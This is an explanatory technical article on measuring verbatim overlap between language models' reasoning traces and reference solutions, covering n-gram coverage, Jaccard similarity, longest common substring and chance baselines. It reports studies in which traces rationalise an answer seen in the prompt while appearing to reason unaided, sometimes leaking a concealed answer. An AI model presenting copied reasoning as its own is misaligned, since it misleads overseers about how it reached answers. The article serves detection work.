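# Verbatim overlap metrics for finding reference text reproduced in model reasoning traces

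## What does it mean for a reasoning trace to copy a reference text?

Verbatim overlap metrics measure how much text two documents share word for word. Plagiarism checkers use them on student essays, and AI developers use them to look for test questions in training data. They can also help detect a newer kind of copying, in which a language model seems to work through a problem but reproduces the steps of a solution it had access to.

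The text being checked for copying is the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) follows the history of these traces from prompts that asked for steps to today's reasoning models, which developers train mainly by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the trace contains. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the trace is valid. The paper's experiment used synthetic school problems in which a program can check every step. Small models trained only on valid traces still wrote invalid ones before 31.6% of their correct answers on the hardest problems.

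The reference text is the worked solution, bare answer or hint that we compare the trace with. Copying is easier to detect when the reference is a worked solution, which *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of training methods in which a model teaches itself, defines as the reference derivation together with its final answer. A derivation has whole sentences that a model can repeat, whereas any correct solution will contain a bare answer such as "143" whether or not the model copied it.

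A reasoning trace copies a reference text when it contains certain words because the model had access to that text while generating the trace. Whether the two texts match is a separate question that is much easier to answer.

### How the reference comes into view

Solutions end up in a model's prompt mostly because developers put them there, usually to make training data. The practice goes back at least to *STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"), in which Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked a model for a rationale and an answer to each problem in a dataset, then trained it on the rationales that led to correct answers. The model had nothing to learn from the problems it got wrong, so for those they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint (in one case the word "CORRECT" beside the option "grocery cart") and asked for a rationale again. They left the hint out of the training example,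 so anyone who inspects such a dataset later will see only a problem and a rationale, as though the model had reasoned unaided.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, define reverse chain-of-thought generation as writing a chain of reasoning $R$ that leads from a question $Q$ to an answer $A$ fixed in advance. Such a trace comes from the distribution $P(R \mid Q, A)$, whereas a model in normal use has only the question and must draw from $P(R \mid Q)$. In their study, the answer was a complete chatbot response, which left plenty of text to copy.

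Reverse generation is appealing because it needs only one model call per question. The usual alternative, rejection sampling, has a model attempt each question from scratch and keeps an attempt that ends correctly, which can take many tries on a hard question. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used reverse generation to produce traces for about 285,500 mathematics problems, though student models trained on these traces score lower than those trained on rejection-sampled traces. The prompt told the model to conceal the answer, but some traces mentioned the expected answer, and some mentioned the instruction to conceal it.

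*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) provides a similar example from medicine. The researchers gave Qwen3-32B background text, a question, the answer options and the correct option, and asked for reasoning. They discarded traces that ended on the wrong option, fewer than 5% of the total. This filter is weak because the prompt includes the correct option, so a trace that merely argues for the given answer will pass.

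On-policy self-distillation, by contrast, uses one model as both student and teacher (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, 2026). The student sees only the problem and writes an attempt. The teacher also has the worked solution in its prompt, and at every position in the student's attempt it gives its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Because the teacher writes no text for the student to copy, the solution can reach the student's traces only through changes to the model's weights.

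A model trained this way can mention a reference solution that its prompt does not contain. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) shows one such model writing "the reference solution says 'No', which contradicts my calculation". *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a model explicitly appealed to a reference, answer key or hint that was not there. After training with full solutions, the rate was 3.0% on the training problems and 2.2% on held-out problems. It fell to 0.5% and 0.4% when the teacher saw a structured outline instead. The model had not trained on the held-out problems, so a mention of a reference solution in a trace does not prove there was one to copy.

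Sometimes a model sees only part of the reference. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) makes benchmarks easier by putting the opening of a worked solution in the prompt, or the whole solution with a random share of its words masked. A copying check should then compare the trace only with the part the model saw. Any match with the hidden part needs some other explanation.

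### An example with three traces

A small counting problem can illustrate most of the distinctions. How many positive integers up to 1000 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7? The reference text appears below as its author typed it in LaTeX, a typesetting language, followed by three traces.

> Reference: `Write $n = 7k + 3$ with $k \geq 0$. Since $n \leq 1{,}000$, we have $7k \leq 997$, so $k \leq 142$, and there are 143 such integers.`
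>
> Trace A: Write n = 7k + 3 with k ≥ 0. Since n ≤ 1000, we have 7k ≤ 997, so k ≤ 142, and there are 143 such integers.
>
> Trace B: Any such number is three more than a multiple of seven, say 7m + 3, where m starts at zero. Staying within 1000 means 7m can be at most 997, which caps m at 142. Counting m = 0 as well gives 143 numbers.
>
> Trace C: The numbers are 3, 10, 17, ..., 997. Counting them gives (997 − 3)/7 + 1 = 143.

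Suppose the models that wrote A and B had the reference in their prompts, and the model that wrote C had only the problem. A good detector should flag A, which differs from the reference only in notation. B is also a copy, with the same substitution and the same bounds in the same order, but its wording is new throughout, so string matching may well miss it. C lists the numbers and counts them, a different method that happens to be just as short, so it is not a copy.

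To compare such texts, a program first splits them into tokens, the units it counts. A token can be a word or one of the pieces, often shorter than a word, that a model's tokeniser produces, and a count means little unless the reader knows which. In this example, a token is anything between spaces after a clean-up that removes punctuation and dollar signs and turns LaTeX commands into ordinary symbols. The reference then has 29 tokens. Without the clean-up, even A would match only in fragments, because the dollar signs interrupt the formulas.

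An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. For example, "k ≤ 142" is a 3-gram that occurs in both the reference and trace A. A run of k consecutive characters is usually called a k-gram, and this k is unrelated to the k in the example.

A substring is an unbroken run of any length. A subsequence keeps the order but allows gaps. The tokens 3, 997 and 143 appear in that order in both the reference and trace C, so they form a common subsequence, although no two of them are adjacent in either text.

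Trace A shares a substring of all 29 tokens with the reference. B's longest shared substring is "+ 3", which is two tokens, and C never shares more than one token in a row. By this measure, the paraphrased copy and the innocent solution look almost the same.

The number 997 appears in both the reference and C, although C's model never saw the reference. It is 1000 − 3, the upper limit on 7k, in the reference and the last number on the list in C. The two quantities happen to be equal here, so a shared number that seems like a sign of copying can be a coincidence.

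### Four causes of shared text

A trace can share text with a reference because the model copied it from the prompt, because it recalled it from training data, because it worked the problem out and ended up with the same words, or because both texts quote the problem statement. A string match shows that the text is shared, but not which of these causes produced it. Trace A would be the same 29 tokens if the model had memorised the solution from a website or, less plausibly, written it all from scratch.

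The best evidence of copying from the prompt comes from experiments that change what the prompt contains. In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) had the teacher from self-distillation write out answers, which it does not do in ordinary training. They used competition problems that the model had failed in all twelve earlier attempts. New attempts succeeded at most 2.93% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and between 40.54% and 64.20% of the time, depending on model size, when it also contained the worked solution. A solution to a different problem barely helped, so the gain came from the content of the matching solution.

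They then had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, compare answers written with and without the solution. Of 105 cases where it confirmed that the solution had turned a wrong answer into a right one, it labelled 35 (33.3%) as close reproduction. On OpenThoughts, a different collection of problems, the count was 4 out of 40. The samples are small, and only one model did the labelling. The label covers any answer that follows distinctive steps of the reference, whatever its wording, so it would apply to trace B as well as trace A. A string match would presumably catch a smaller share.

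A model that saw a published solution during training may be able to reproduce it from memory, even when the solution is not in the prompt. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation as token-exact retrieval. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes a test that gives a model the first part of a benchmark problem and checks whether it can supply the rest. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) cites a result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B saw the first 60% of each problem in the MATH-500 benchmark and completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. The test covers problems, not solutions, but a model that has memorised a problem has quite possibly seen its solution too. This is a problem for overlap metrics because recall can produce matches as long as those produced by copying.

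Identical words do not prove recall either. Anand ran the completion test on problems from the 2026 round of AIME, an American mathematics competition, which took place after the release of all seven models in the study. When the models were given 80% of a problem, they still completed the rest word for word in 6.2% of cases. This is because AIME problems tend to end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left after the first 80%. When the models were given 60% or less, there were no exact matches.

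Solutions have predictable passages of the same kind. Anyone solving the counting problem would finish with something like "There are 143 such integers." The logic of a problem can also dictate the order of the steps. In a sample problem from Puduppully and colleagues, one quantity has to come first and another last in any valid solution. Two people working independently will therefore share that order, and the more formulaic the notation, the more wording they will share too.

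Quoting the problem is the most innocent cause of shared text and perhaps the easiest to overlook. Many traces and many worked solutions begin by restating the question. Suppose the reference and trace C both opened with a sentence containing "leave remainder 3 on division by 7". C would then share a run of seven tokens with the reference, while B, the paraphrased copy, would still share two. A detector that ranked traces by their longest match would put C above B, even though C did not copy the reference.

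Peng and colleagues guard against this in their overlap score, which counts single words and gives rare ones more weight. Before counting, they remove from the answer every content word that already appears in the question. This handles overlap caused by quoting the question, but not the other innocent causes. In the counting problem, this step would remove "integers", "1000" and "3" from the reference and leave the numbers 0, 997, 142 and 143, two of which appear in trace C. A blind trace, which a model writes without the reference text in view, can show how much of this kind of overlap to expect without copying.

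## How is n-gram overlap counted, and how large should n be?

To compare a reasoning trace with a reference text, a program lists every n-gram in each and looks for those that occur in both. With n = 3, the reference solution to the counting problem gives "Write n =", then "n = 7k", then "= 7k +", each starting one token after the one before. A text of r tokens has r − n + 1 n-grams, so the 29-token reference has 27 3-grams and 22 8-grams.

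An n-gram overlap score depends on n and on what the match count is divided by. A bad choice of either can give an obvious copy a score near zero.

### What to divide by

Write $G_n(R)$ for the set of distinct n-grams in the reference text and $G_n(T)$ for the set in the trace. Reference coverage is the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the trace:

$$\text{coverage}_n = \frac{|G_n(R) \cap G_n(T)|}{|G_n(R)|}$$

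Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, called this fraction "containment" and used it to ask whether one document is roughly contained in another. Jaccard similarity, which Broder called "resemblance", divides the same matches by the number of distinct n-grams in the two texts together:

$$J_n = \frac{|G_n(R) \cap G_n(T)|}{|G_n(R) \cup G_n(T)|}$$

The trace overlap rate is the share of the trace's n-grams that occur in the reference. For a trace of m tokens $t_1, \dots, t_m$ it is

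$$\text{overlap}_n = \frac{1}{m-n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-n+1} \mathbf{1}\left[(t_i,\dots,t_{i+n-1}) \in G_n(R)\right]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the n-gram starting at position i occurs in the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Copy Less, Ground More*, use this formula to measure copying from a prompt, with the whole prompt in place of R.

The three measures can give very different values for the same pair of texts. Suppose a model copies a 150-token solution whole into a trace of 8,000 tokens. With n = 8, all 143 of the solution's n-grams occur in the trace, so coverage is 100%, but those 143 are only about 2% of the trace's 7,993 n-grams. The table adds two cases. Its values hold when the texts share only the copied passage and neither text repeats an n-gram.

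| Case (n = 8) | Reference coverage | Trace overlap rate | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150-token solution, all of it copied into an 8,000-token trace | 100% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 60 tokens of that solution copied into an 8,000-token trace | 37% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 200-token trace that consists entirely of text from a 3,000-token reference | 6.4% | 100% | 6.4% |

Coverage is the right measure of whether the solution ended up in the trace. The overlap rate is a better measure of how much of the trace is unoriginal, and only it detects the last case, where a short trace reproduces a small part of a long reference.

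Jaccard similarity is a poor choice for either question, because it can never exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger. It suits texts of similar length. Lyon, Malcolm and Dickerson used it for such texts in *Detecting short passages of similar text in large document collections*, taking a score above 0.03 on word 3-grams as a sign of copying. They switched to containment when one text was much longer than the other. The fully copied solution in the first row has a Jaccard similarity under 0.02, so the 0.03 threshold would miss it.

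Scores can also differ because of how repeated n-grams are counted. Broder's example, "a rose is a rose is a rose", has five 4-grams but only three distinct ones. Coverage, as defined above, ignores repeats, while the overlap rate counts every position in the trace. If a trace copies one 20-token sentence from the 150-token solution and then repeats it nine more times while checking it, coverage stays at 9% but the overlap rate rises from 0.16% to 1.6%. Anyone comparing scores from two programs should check how each handles repeats.

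### Matched n-grams and matched tokens

A program can also count the tokens inside matches instead of the matching n-grams. An unbroken run of L shared tokens contains L − n + 1 n-grams, so with n = 8, a 9-token run counts as two n-grams or nine tokens. The two counts differ most when a copy contains small edits because, as Broder points out, changing one token affects n of the n-grams.

If the model had also renamed the variable k to j in trace A, the near-perfect copy from the counting problem, four of the 29 tokens would change (7k twice and k twice), leaving unbroken runs of 3, 3, 8, 3 and 8 tokens.

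| n | Matched n-grams | Tokens inside a match |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 of 27 (56%) | 25 of 29 (86%) |
| 5 | 8 of 25 (32%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| 8 | 2 of 22 (9%) | 16 of 29 (55%) |
| 9 | 0 of 21 (0%) | 0 of 29 (0%) |

Anyone reading the edited trace beside the reference would call it a copy. Yet its coverage at n = 8 is 55% or 9%, depending on which unit the program counts, and at n = 9 it is zero for both units. A threshold of "50% coverage" therefore means little unless n and the unit are both stated.

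Counting tokens is less sensitive to edits. I would not call either count wrong, but neither records the order of the matched passages. In Broder's example, the sequences "a c a b a" and "a b a c a" contain exactly the same 2-grams. A larger n leaves less room for such rearrangement but makes the count more sensitive to edits.

### How many matches should chance produce?

Setting n to 1 handles edits best, but small values of n also pick up accidental matches. At n = 1, trace C, the innocent solution, contains 6 of the reference's 24 distinct tokens (25%), and trace B, the paraphrased copy, contains 9 (38%). A rough calculation shows how quickly accidental matches disappear as n grows.

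Choose one position in the trace and one in the reference at random. Let p be the probability that the tokens at two such positions are the same. If every token were independent of its neighbours, the n tokens starting at those positions would all agree with probability $p^n$. There are roughly m × r ways to choose the pair of positions, so the expected number of accidental matches is

$$E \approx m\,r\,p^n$$

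In *Estimating evolutionary distances between genomic sequences from spaced-word matches*, Morgenstern, Zhu and colleagues (2015) use the same reasoning to work out how many short strings two DNA sequences share by chance. They calculate p as $\sum_a f_a^2$, where $f_a$ is the relative frequency of each letter a. For text, a would range over tokens.

An 8,000-token trace and a 150-token reference have 1.2 million pairs of positions. If p = 0.1, we expect 12 accidental matches at n = 5 and 0.012 at n = 8. The probability of at least one match cannot exceed the expected number, so on these assumptions a trace that did not copy the reference has at most a 1.2% chance of sharing any 8-gram with it.

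That is low for one trace but not for a dataset. If a dataset the size of Tang and colleagues' had 285,500 pairs of these lengths and no copying, we would expect about 3,400 accidental 8-gram matches. A rule that flags a trace for a single match therefore needs a larger n than one that requires matches covering, say, half the reference.

The required n also depends heavily on p. In the 29-token reference, two different positions chosen at random hold the same token about 1.5% of the time, so a p of 0.1 looks cautious for words. For numbers that a tokeniser has split into single digits, 0.1 is about right, since there are only ten digits. To keep the expected number of accidental matches below 0.05 for the lengths above, n must be at least 5 if p is 0.015, 8 if p is 0.1, and 15 if p is 0.3.

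The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* uses a similar shortcut for uneven character frequencies. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 14.3 million possible 5-character strings, far more than an email contains. But common letters dominate, so the chapter recommends calculating as if there were only 20 characters. It suggests runs of 5 characters for emails and 9 for research articles. These values don't indicate how many words to use, because 9 characters may be less than two words.

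### Why real text shares more than this

The calculation assumes that each token is independent of the one before it, which is badly wrong for mathematical writing. For example, "Without loss of generality we may assume that" is eight words long, and the fourth is easy to guess from the first three. With p = 0.1, the formula puts the probability of agreement at a given pair of positions at one in 100 million. But if a tenth of reference solutions and a tenth of traces use the phrase, independently of each other, one pair of texts in a hundred will share it, so this phrase alone would produce nearly as many matches as the formula predicts in total.

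Some evidence suggests that innocent matches decline slowly as n grows. Barrón-Cedeño and Rosso (2009), in *On Automatic Plagiarism Detection Based on n-Grams Comparison*, compared different documents by one author on one topic, averaging 3,700 words each. Two such documents shared 16.9% of their single words, 11.3% of their 2-grams, 5.7% of their 3-grams and 3.1% of their 4-grams. From n = 2 onwards, each extra word roughly halves the share, whereas p = 0.1 would cut it tenfold. If halving is typical, a trace twice as long needs an n one word larger to keep the number of innocent matches steady. I would not extrapolate this far beyond four words, though, and mathematical solutions may behave differently.

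When n is small, a text can score high just because the comparison text is long. Lyon and colleagues took nine of the Federalist Papers, eighteenth-century essays on the American constitution, and compared each with a collection of the others totalling 162,655 words. Between 23% and 37% of an essay's 3-grams also occurred in the collection. Length also affects reference coverage, because a longer trace has more chances to contain each of the reference's n-grams. If two traces have equal coverage at n = 3 but one is ten times as long, that coverage may be much weaker evidence of copying in the longer trace.

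Reasoning models are especially repetitive. In *Accelerated Test-Time Scaling with Model-Free Speculative Sampling*, Song, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model reuses the same text across attempts, because they wanted to speed up generation by guessing its next tokens from earlier attempts. They sampled 16 independent attempts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at problems from the 2024 AIME. Up to 97% of 2-grams and 80% of 4-grams occurred at least twice among the 16 attempts. Even with two attempts, more than 90% of 2-grams recurred.

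None of these attempts could have copied from another, though the figures overstate the overlap between separate traces because they also count n-grams repeated within a single attempt. A short human-written solution would presumably share much less with a trace than the model's attempts share with each other, but many reference solutions now come from models. If the same model wrote both the reference and the trace, a high score at n = 4 could result solely from its usual phrasing.

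Raising n does not remove every false positive, since both texts may quote the same source. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) searched a large training corpus for the lyrics of songs released after the corpus's cut-off date. One song by The Weeknd had about 20% coverage at n = 7 because it quotes a poem from 1910. Similarly, if the trace and the reference both quote a long question, the shared text can produce matches at any commonly used n.

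Matches also come in clumps. Two texts that share a 12-token phrase share five 8-grams, but those five are one coincidence. Forêt, Kantorovitz and Burden (2006) studied random sequences in *Asymptotic behaviour and optimal word size for exact and approximate word matches* and found that the number of matches between short sequences roughly follows a compound Poisson distribution, which describes events that arrive in clusters. They also warn that real sequences may break the independence assumption, which can distort judgements of statistical significance. So it would be a mistake to put the expected count into a textbook formula and report the result as the probability that a trace contains no copied text.

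For these reasons I would use the chance estimate only to rule out values of n that are too small, such as n = 3 for a long trace. A value such as n = 8 could still be too small even if the estimate doesn't rule it out.

### How much do models copy from their prompts?

Fang and colleagues, who studied copying from long prompts, made the largest set of measurements on reasoning traces. They gave seven models problems from GSM-Infinite, a benchmark of arithmetic word problems in which the necessary facts are mixed with a lot of irrelevant numerical description. Each problem takes 10 to 20 operations to solve. The prompts were about 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens long, and they calculated the trace overlap rate against the whole prompt at n = 3 and n = 10. The tokens are apparently tokeniser pieces.

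With the shortest prompts, the 3-gram rate ranged from 20.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 43.7% for Qwen3.5-9B. It rose with prompt length in all seven models (the other five were DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-3.5-Plus, GLM-4.7, QwQ-32B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B). At 64,000 tokens, Claude's rate was 29.7%, and Qwen-3.5-Plus's had risen from 41.5% to 70.8%. Some of the rise at n = 3 could come from chance matches, because a longer prompt contains more 3-grams. Chance is a weaker explanation at n = 10, where Qwen3.5-9B still had an overlap rate of 52.7% with the longest prompts.

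Fang and colleagues regard 10-gram matches as unambiguous evidence of deliberate transcription. I think this is mostly right but slightly too strong for this benchmark. A program generated both the problems and the filler, so many sentences probably follow the same templates. A model that restates a fact in the template's wording will produce a match without deliberately transcribing anything.

They then compared copying with accuracy, using DeepSeek-V3.2 and the longest prompts as their main case. The paper lists results by difficulty level, and adding them up gives these totals.

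| 10-gram overlap with the prompt | Traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 208 | 55% |
| 20% to 40% | 721 | 64% |
| 40% to 60% | 105 | 11% |
| 60% or more | 16 | 0% |

Overall accuracy drops sharply above 40% overlap, a range that contains only 121 of the 1,050 traces. The drop appears at every difficulty level, so hard problems alone do not explain it. The paper summarises the results as higher overlap going with lower accuracy, but in six of the seven difficulty levels accuracy is higher between 20% and 40% overlap than below 20%.

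It is less clear that copying causes the failures. Traces below 40% overlap averaged about 21,000 tokens, while those with the most overlap averaged more than 58,000. A model may well start copying the prompt because it is already failing to solve the problem. In two of the smaller Qwen models, most of the high-overlap traces ran out of tokens, so a wrong result there may just mean that the trace ended before the model gave an answer.

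Much of the copying was also useful, since a model that has to find a dozen facts in a 64,000-token prompt has good reason to write them down. A program built the problems, so the researchers knew which sentences of each prompt were relevant and could calculate 10-gram overlap with the relevant and irrelevant parts separately. Correct traces copied more from the relevant sentences and less from the rest. Five of the six other models showed a similar pattern, and the exception, Claude, copied little.

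The prompts contained no solutions, so these rates don't measure how often models copy them. They do show that if a detector compares a trace with its entire prompt, a trace that copies no solution could score 30% or 70% by restating the problem, and copying a solution would add very little to that score. The comparison should use the reference text alone, and it helps to delete from $G_n(R)$ any n-gram that also occurs in the problem statement, as Peng and colleagues do with single words.

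Fang and colleagues made a similar deletion when they used overlap as a training signal, excluding n-grams found in both the relevant and irrelevant text from the penalty for copying irrelevant text. Their reward for a trace is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 times its overlap with the relevant text, minus 0.3 times its overlap with the irrelevant text. With prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, Qwen3.5-9B had an average benchmark score of 81.3 when trained with this reward, compared with 78.5 when rewarded for accuracy alone. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the reward cut the 3-gram overlap rate on one retrieval benchmark from 35.7% to 27.0%. Rewarding overlap with the relevant text without penalising overlap with the irrelevant text made both models worse, and doubled the length of the larger model's traces on the same retrieval benchmark.

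Training used n = 3, although the earlier diagnosis of the problem used n = 10. Short n-grams match more often, which gives the model more frequent feedback, and an occasional false match does little harm during training. The average score fell to 80.0 with n = 5 and 79.8 with n = 10. False matches matter more in a detector, where they may count as evidence that a trace is dishonest.

### Choosing n

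Plagiarism researchers have mostly preferred small values of n. Barrón-Cedeño and Rosso tested how well word n-grams identified newspaper sentences that reused text from a press agency. The best results came from n = 2 and n = 3, with F-measures (a combined score for catching true cases and avoiding false ones) of 0.68 and 0.66. Single words gave too many false alarms, and from n = 4 upwards small changes in wording hid too many true cases. Lyon and colleagues reached a similar view using two news reports that probably had a common source. The second report contained 52% of the first's 3-grams, 36% of its 4-grams and 22% of its 5-grams.

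I don't think these values transfer to reasoning traces. The press agency's reports averaged 293 words, and the test compared them with one sentence at a time. A long trace has many more chances for an accidental match, and its style is far more repetitive than newspaper prose. At n = 3, an 8,000-word trace that copied nothing could easily match a fair part of a short solution.

At the other extreme, studies of benchmark contamination often use 13-word runs, a rule made for searching enormous training corpora. There is evidence that values of n above 8 miss true cases, and in trace A the renamed variable is enough to cause a miss.

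For a worked solution of 100 words or more and a trace of several thousand, n = 8 words seems a reasonable starting point. It excludes most accidental matches but can still detect lightly edited copying. I would also calculate coverage at n = 5. When both scores are high, the trace contains long stretches of the reference. A high score at n = 5 with a low one at n = 8 could mean an edited copy, like the one with the renamed variable (32% at n = 5, 9% at n = 8), or just shared stock phrases. Blind traces for the same problem are the best way to tell these apart.

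### Words or tokeniser pieces?

All of this assumes that n counts words. Many programs count subword tokens instead, often because the traces are already stored that way, and the same n then covers less text. In ordinary English, four tokens correspond to roughly three words, so an 8-gram of tokens is about six words long. A match that short may be only a stock phrase, such as "without loss of generality we may", which is not evidence of copying.

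The difference is much larger in formulas. The expression `\frac{997 - 3}{7} + 1` has five tokens when split at spaces. A tokeniser might split it into a dozen or more, with separate pieces for the backslash, the braces and perhaps every digit. An 8-gram of these pieces then fits inside a single fraction, and any two texts containing that fraction will match.

Long numbers are even worse. Some tokenisers split them into single digits, while others keep up to three digits together. If each digit is a token, a 12-digit number contains five 8-grams, and every trace that reaches the correct number will contain all five, whether or not the model saw the solution. A word-based count would treat the number as one token, so it would add to the overlap only if the other seven words in an 8-gram also matched.

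Counting overlap in words can miss matches in formulas because their spacing varies. Splitting at spaces turns "7k + 3" into three tokens and "7k+3" into one, so the two do not match. Spacing affects pieces less, but it still matters, since many tokenisers attach a space to the piece that follows it and may treat "143" differently after a space and after a bracket.

A program should split both texts with the same tokeniser, whichever unit it uses and even if different models wrote the texts. Counting words and pieces in a sample of the reference texts gives the ratio for converting a word-based n into pieces. If the references average two pieces per word, 8 words correspond to about 16 pieces. A single ratio will be too low for passages full of formulas and too high for prose, so I would use words unless there is a strong reason not to.

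### When the reference is shorter than n

A five-word hint has no 8-grams, so the denominator of reference coverage is zero. A program might then crash, skip the case or silently record a score of 0. Recording 0 is the most dangerous, because the trace will look as though somebody checked it and found no copying.

One remedy is to lower n to the length of the reference, which checks whether the whole hint occurs verbatim in the trace. The chance estimate then becomes $m\,p^r$, because the reference has only one starting position. For an 8,000-token trace and p = 0.1, a three-token hint should appear about eight times by chance, and an eight-token hint about 0.00008 times. A match is therefore worth looking at for a hint of eight ordinary words, unless it is a stock phrase, but not for a three-token hint.

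When the reference is only a bare answer, even this is pointless, because every correct trace would have 100% coverage. Such cases should be marked unscorable and left out of any average.

Coverage is also coarse for references slightly longer than n. A 10-token hint has three 8-grams, so its coverage can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a 50% threshold requires at least two matches. If the model saw a solution with some words masked, the program should list n-grams separately within each visible fragment, because an n-gram that crosses a gap joins words that were not adjacent in the solution. Fragments shorter than n then contribute nothing to the score.

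## What does the longest common substring show that an n-gram count does not?

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of tokens that occurs in both the trace and the reference text. An n-gram count uses a match length chosen in advance, whereas this measure shows how long the longest match is and where it occurs. Its main weakness is that one edited word in the middle of a copied passage cuts the score roughly in half.

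### Finding the longest run

Write $t_i$ for the tokens of the trace and $s_j$ for those of the reference, and let $L(i,j)$ be the length of the longest shared run that ends at $t_i$ in one text and $s_j$ in the other. If the two tokens differ, no shared run can end there. If they are the same, the run that ended one token earlier in both texts grows by one:

$$L(i,j) = \begin{cases} L(i-1,\,j-1) + 1 & \text{if } t_i = s_j \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

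with $L(0,j) = L(i,0) = 0$. The largest value anywhere in the table is the length of the longest common substring. This way of solving a problem, by filling in a table of smaller ones, is called dynamic programming.

Here is the table for seven tokens of the counting problem. The columns hold the reference, and the rows hold the edited copy of trace A in which the model renamed k to j.

| | 7k | ≤ | 997 | so | k | ≤ | 142 |
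|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7j** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **≤** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **997** | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **so** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **j** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **≤** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **142** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The longest run here is "≤ 997 so", which ends at the 3. The renamed variable in the next row resets the count, so "≤ 142" starts from 1.

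Comparing an 8,000-token trace with a 150-token reference takes a table of 1.2 million cells. The program can discard each row once it has filled the next, so memory is not a problem. This is fast enough for a single pair of texts, but a dataset with hundreds of thousands of pairs may justify a faster method.

*Longest common substring with approximately k mismatches* (Kociumaka, Radoszewski and Starikovskaya, 2017) describes the standard algorithm for finding the longest common substring. The algorithm's running time is proportional to the combined length of the texts. A suffix is the part of a text from some position to the end. If we sort the suffixes of both texts alphabetically, those that begin with the same long passage end up close together, so we need to compare each suffix only with its nearest neighbours from the other text. A data structure called a suffix tree stores this order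 compactly.

A suffix automaton is equally fast. It is the smallest state machine that accepts exactly the suffixes of the reference. Every substring is the beginning of some suffix, so a program can also use the automaton to follow any substring. It works well when many traces share one reference, because the program builds it once and then runs each trace through it.

### What the length adds

Suppose two traces each share sixteen 5-grams with a 150-token solution. The first contains a single copied passage of 20 tokens, and the second contains eight scattered stock phrases of 6 tokens each. Both have a reference coverage of 11% at n = 5. If we instead count the tokens inside matches, coverage is 13% for the first trace and 32% for the second. The longest common substring is 20 tokens in the first trace and 6 in the second.

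A high n-gram score doesn't show how long the copied passages are, either. Fang and colleagues conclude from high 10-gram overlap rates that models copy long contiguous passages from the prompt. That is quite likely true, but the rates only show that the copied runs are at least 10 tokens long. A trace made up of 19-token quotations, each followed by one new token, has a 10-gram overlap rate of 50%. So does a trace whose first half is one unbroken quotation of several thousand tokens and whose second half is new text.

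Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, score a benchmark question by the share of its tokens in the single longest match with the training data. This did better overall in their tests than pooling all the matches. They give two reasons for using only the longest match. One is that pooled matches can come from unrelated documents, which is not a concern when there is only one reference text. The other, which also applies to reasoning traces, is that template phrases such as "to make every square inch of the" inflate a pooled score even though none of them means much alone.

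The longest common substring also gives reviewers a passage to read. A coverage of 23% is hard to dispute or check, but a reviewer can look at a 40-word match and see whether it is a distinctive step of the solution or a restatement of the question. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026), which deals with models trained to imitate particular authors, uses the longest shared run of words as a worst-case indicator. Short runs are usually common phrases, and very long ones mean that the model has reproduced a passage.

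A program can also record the length of the longest match with the reference text that starts at each position in the trace. These lengths are called matching statistics, and the largest is the length of the longest common substring. *Location-Aware Matching Statistics* (2026) uses them instead of n-grams because they do not require a match length to be fixed in advance. Plotting them along a trace would show whether the copying is in one place or several.

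### How long is an accidental match?

The estimate used earlier for n-grams also gives a baseline for the longest run. It predicts about $m\,r\,p^L$ accidental matches of length L, and the longest one should be near the length at which this number falls to 1:

$$L^* \approx \frac{\log(m\,r)}{\log(1/p)}$$

For texts of 8,000 and 150 tokens, this gives about 3 tokens if p is 0.015, 6 if p is 0.1, and 12 if p is 0.3.

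Arratia and Waterman proved the corresponding law for two random sequences of equal length n. *On the shortest distance between orbits and the longest common substring problem* (2018) reports their result that the length of the longest match divided by log n tends to 2/log(1/p), which agrees with the formula above when m = r = n. The paper extends this to sequences where each token depends on earlier ones, provided the dependence fades quickly enough. The Rényi entropy, which is lower for more predictable text, then replaces log(1/p), so more predictable text has longer accidental matches.

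The baseline grows only logarithmically with the length of the trace. At p = 0.1, a trace ten times as long raises it by one token. Coverage at small n is much more sensitive to length.

The baseline is too low for real prose, though, where a single stock phrase can be eight words long. In the plagiarism study by Barrón-Cedeño and Rosso, two documents on one topic shared about 115 4-grams. If each extra word halves that number, shared runs disappear at around 11 words, whereas the formula with p = 0.1 predicts 7 for documents of that length. The 11 is extrapolated well beyond the four words that the study measured, so it only roughly indicates how far off the formula may be.

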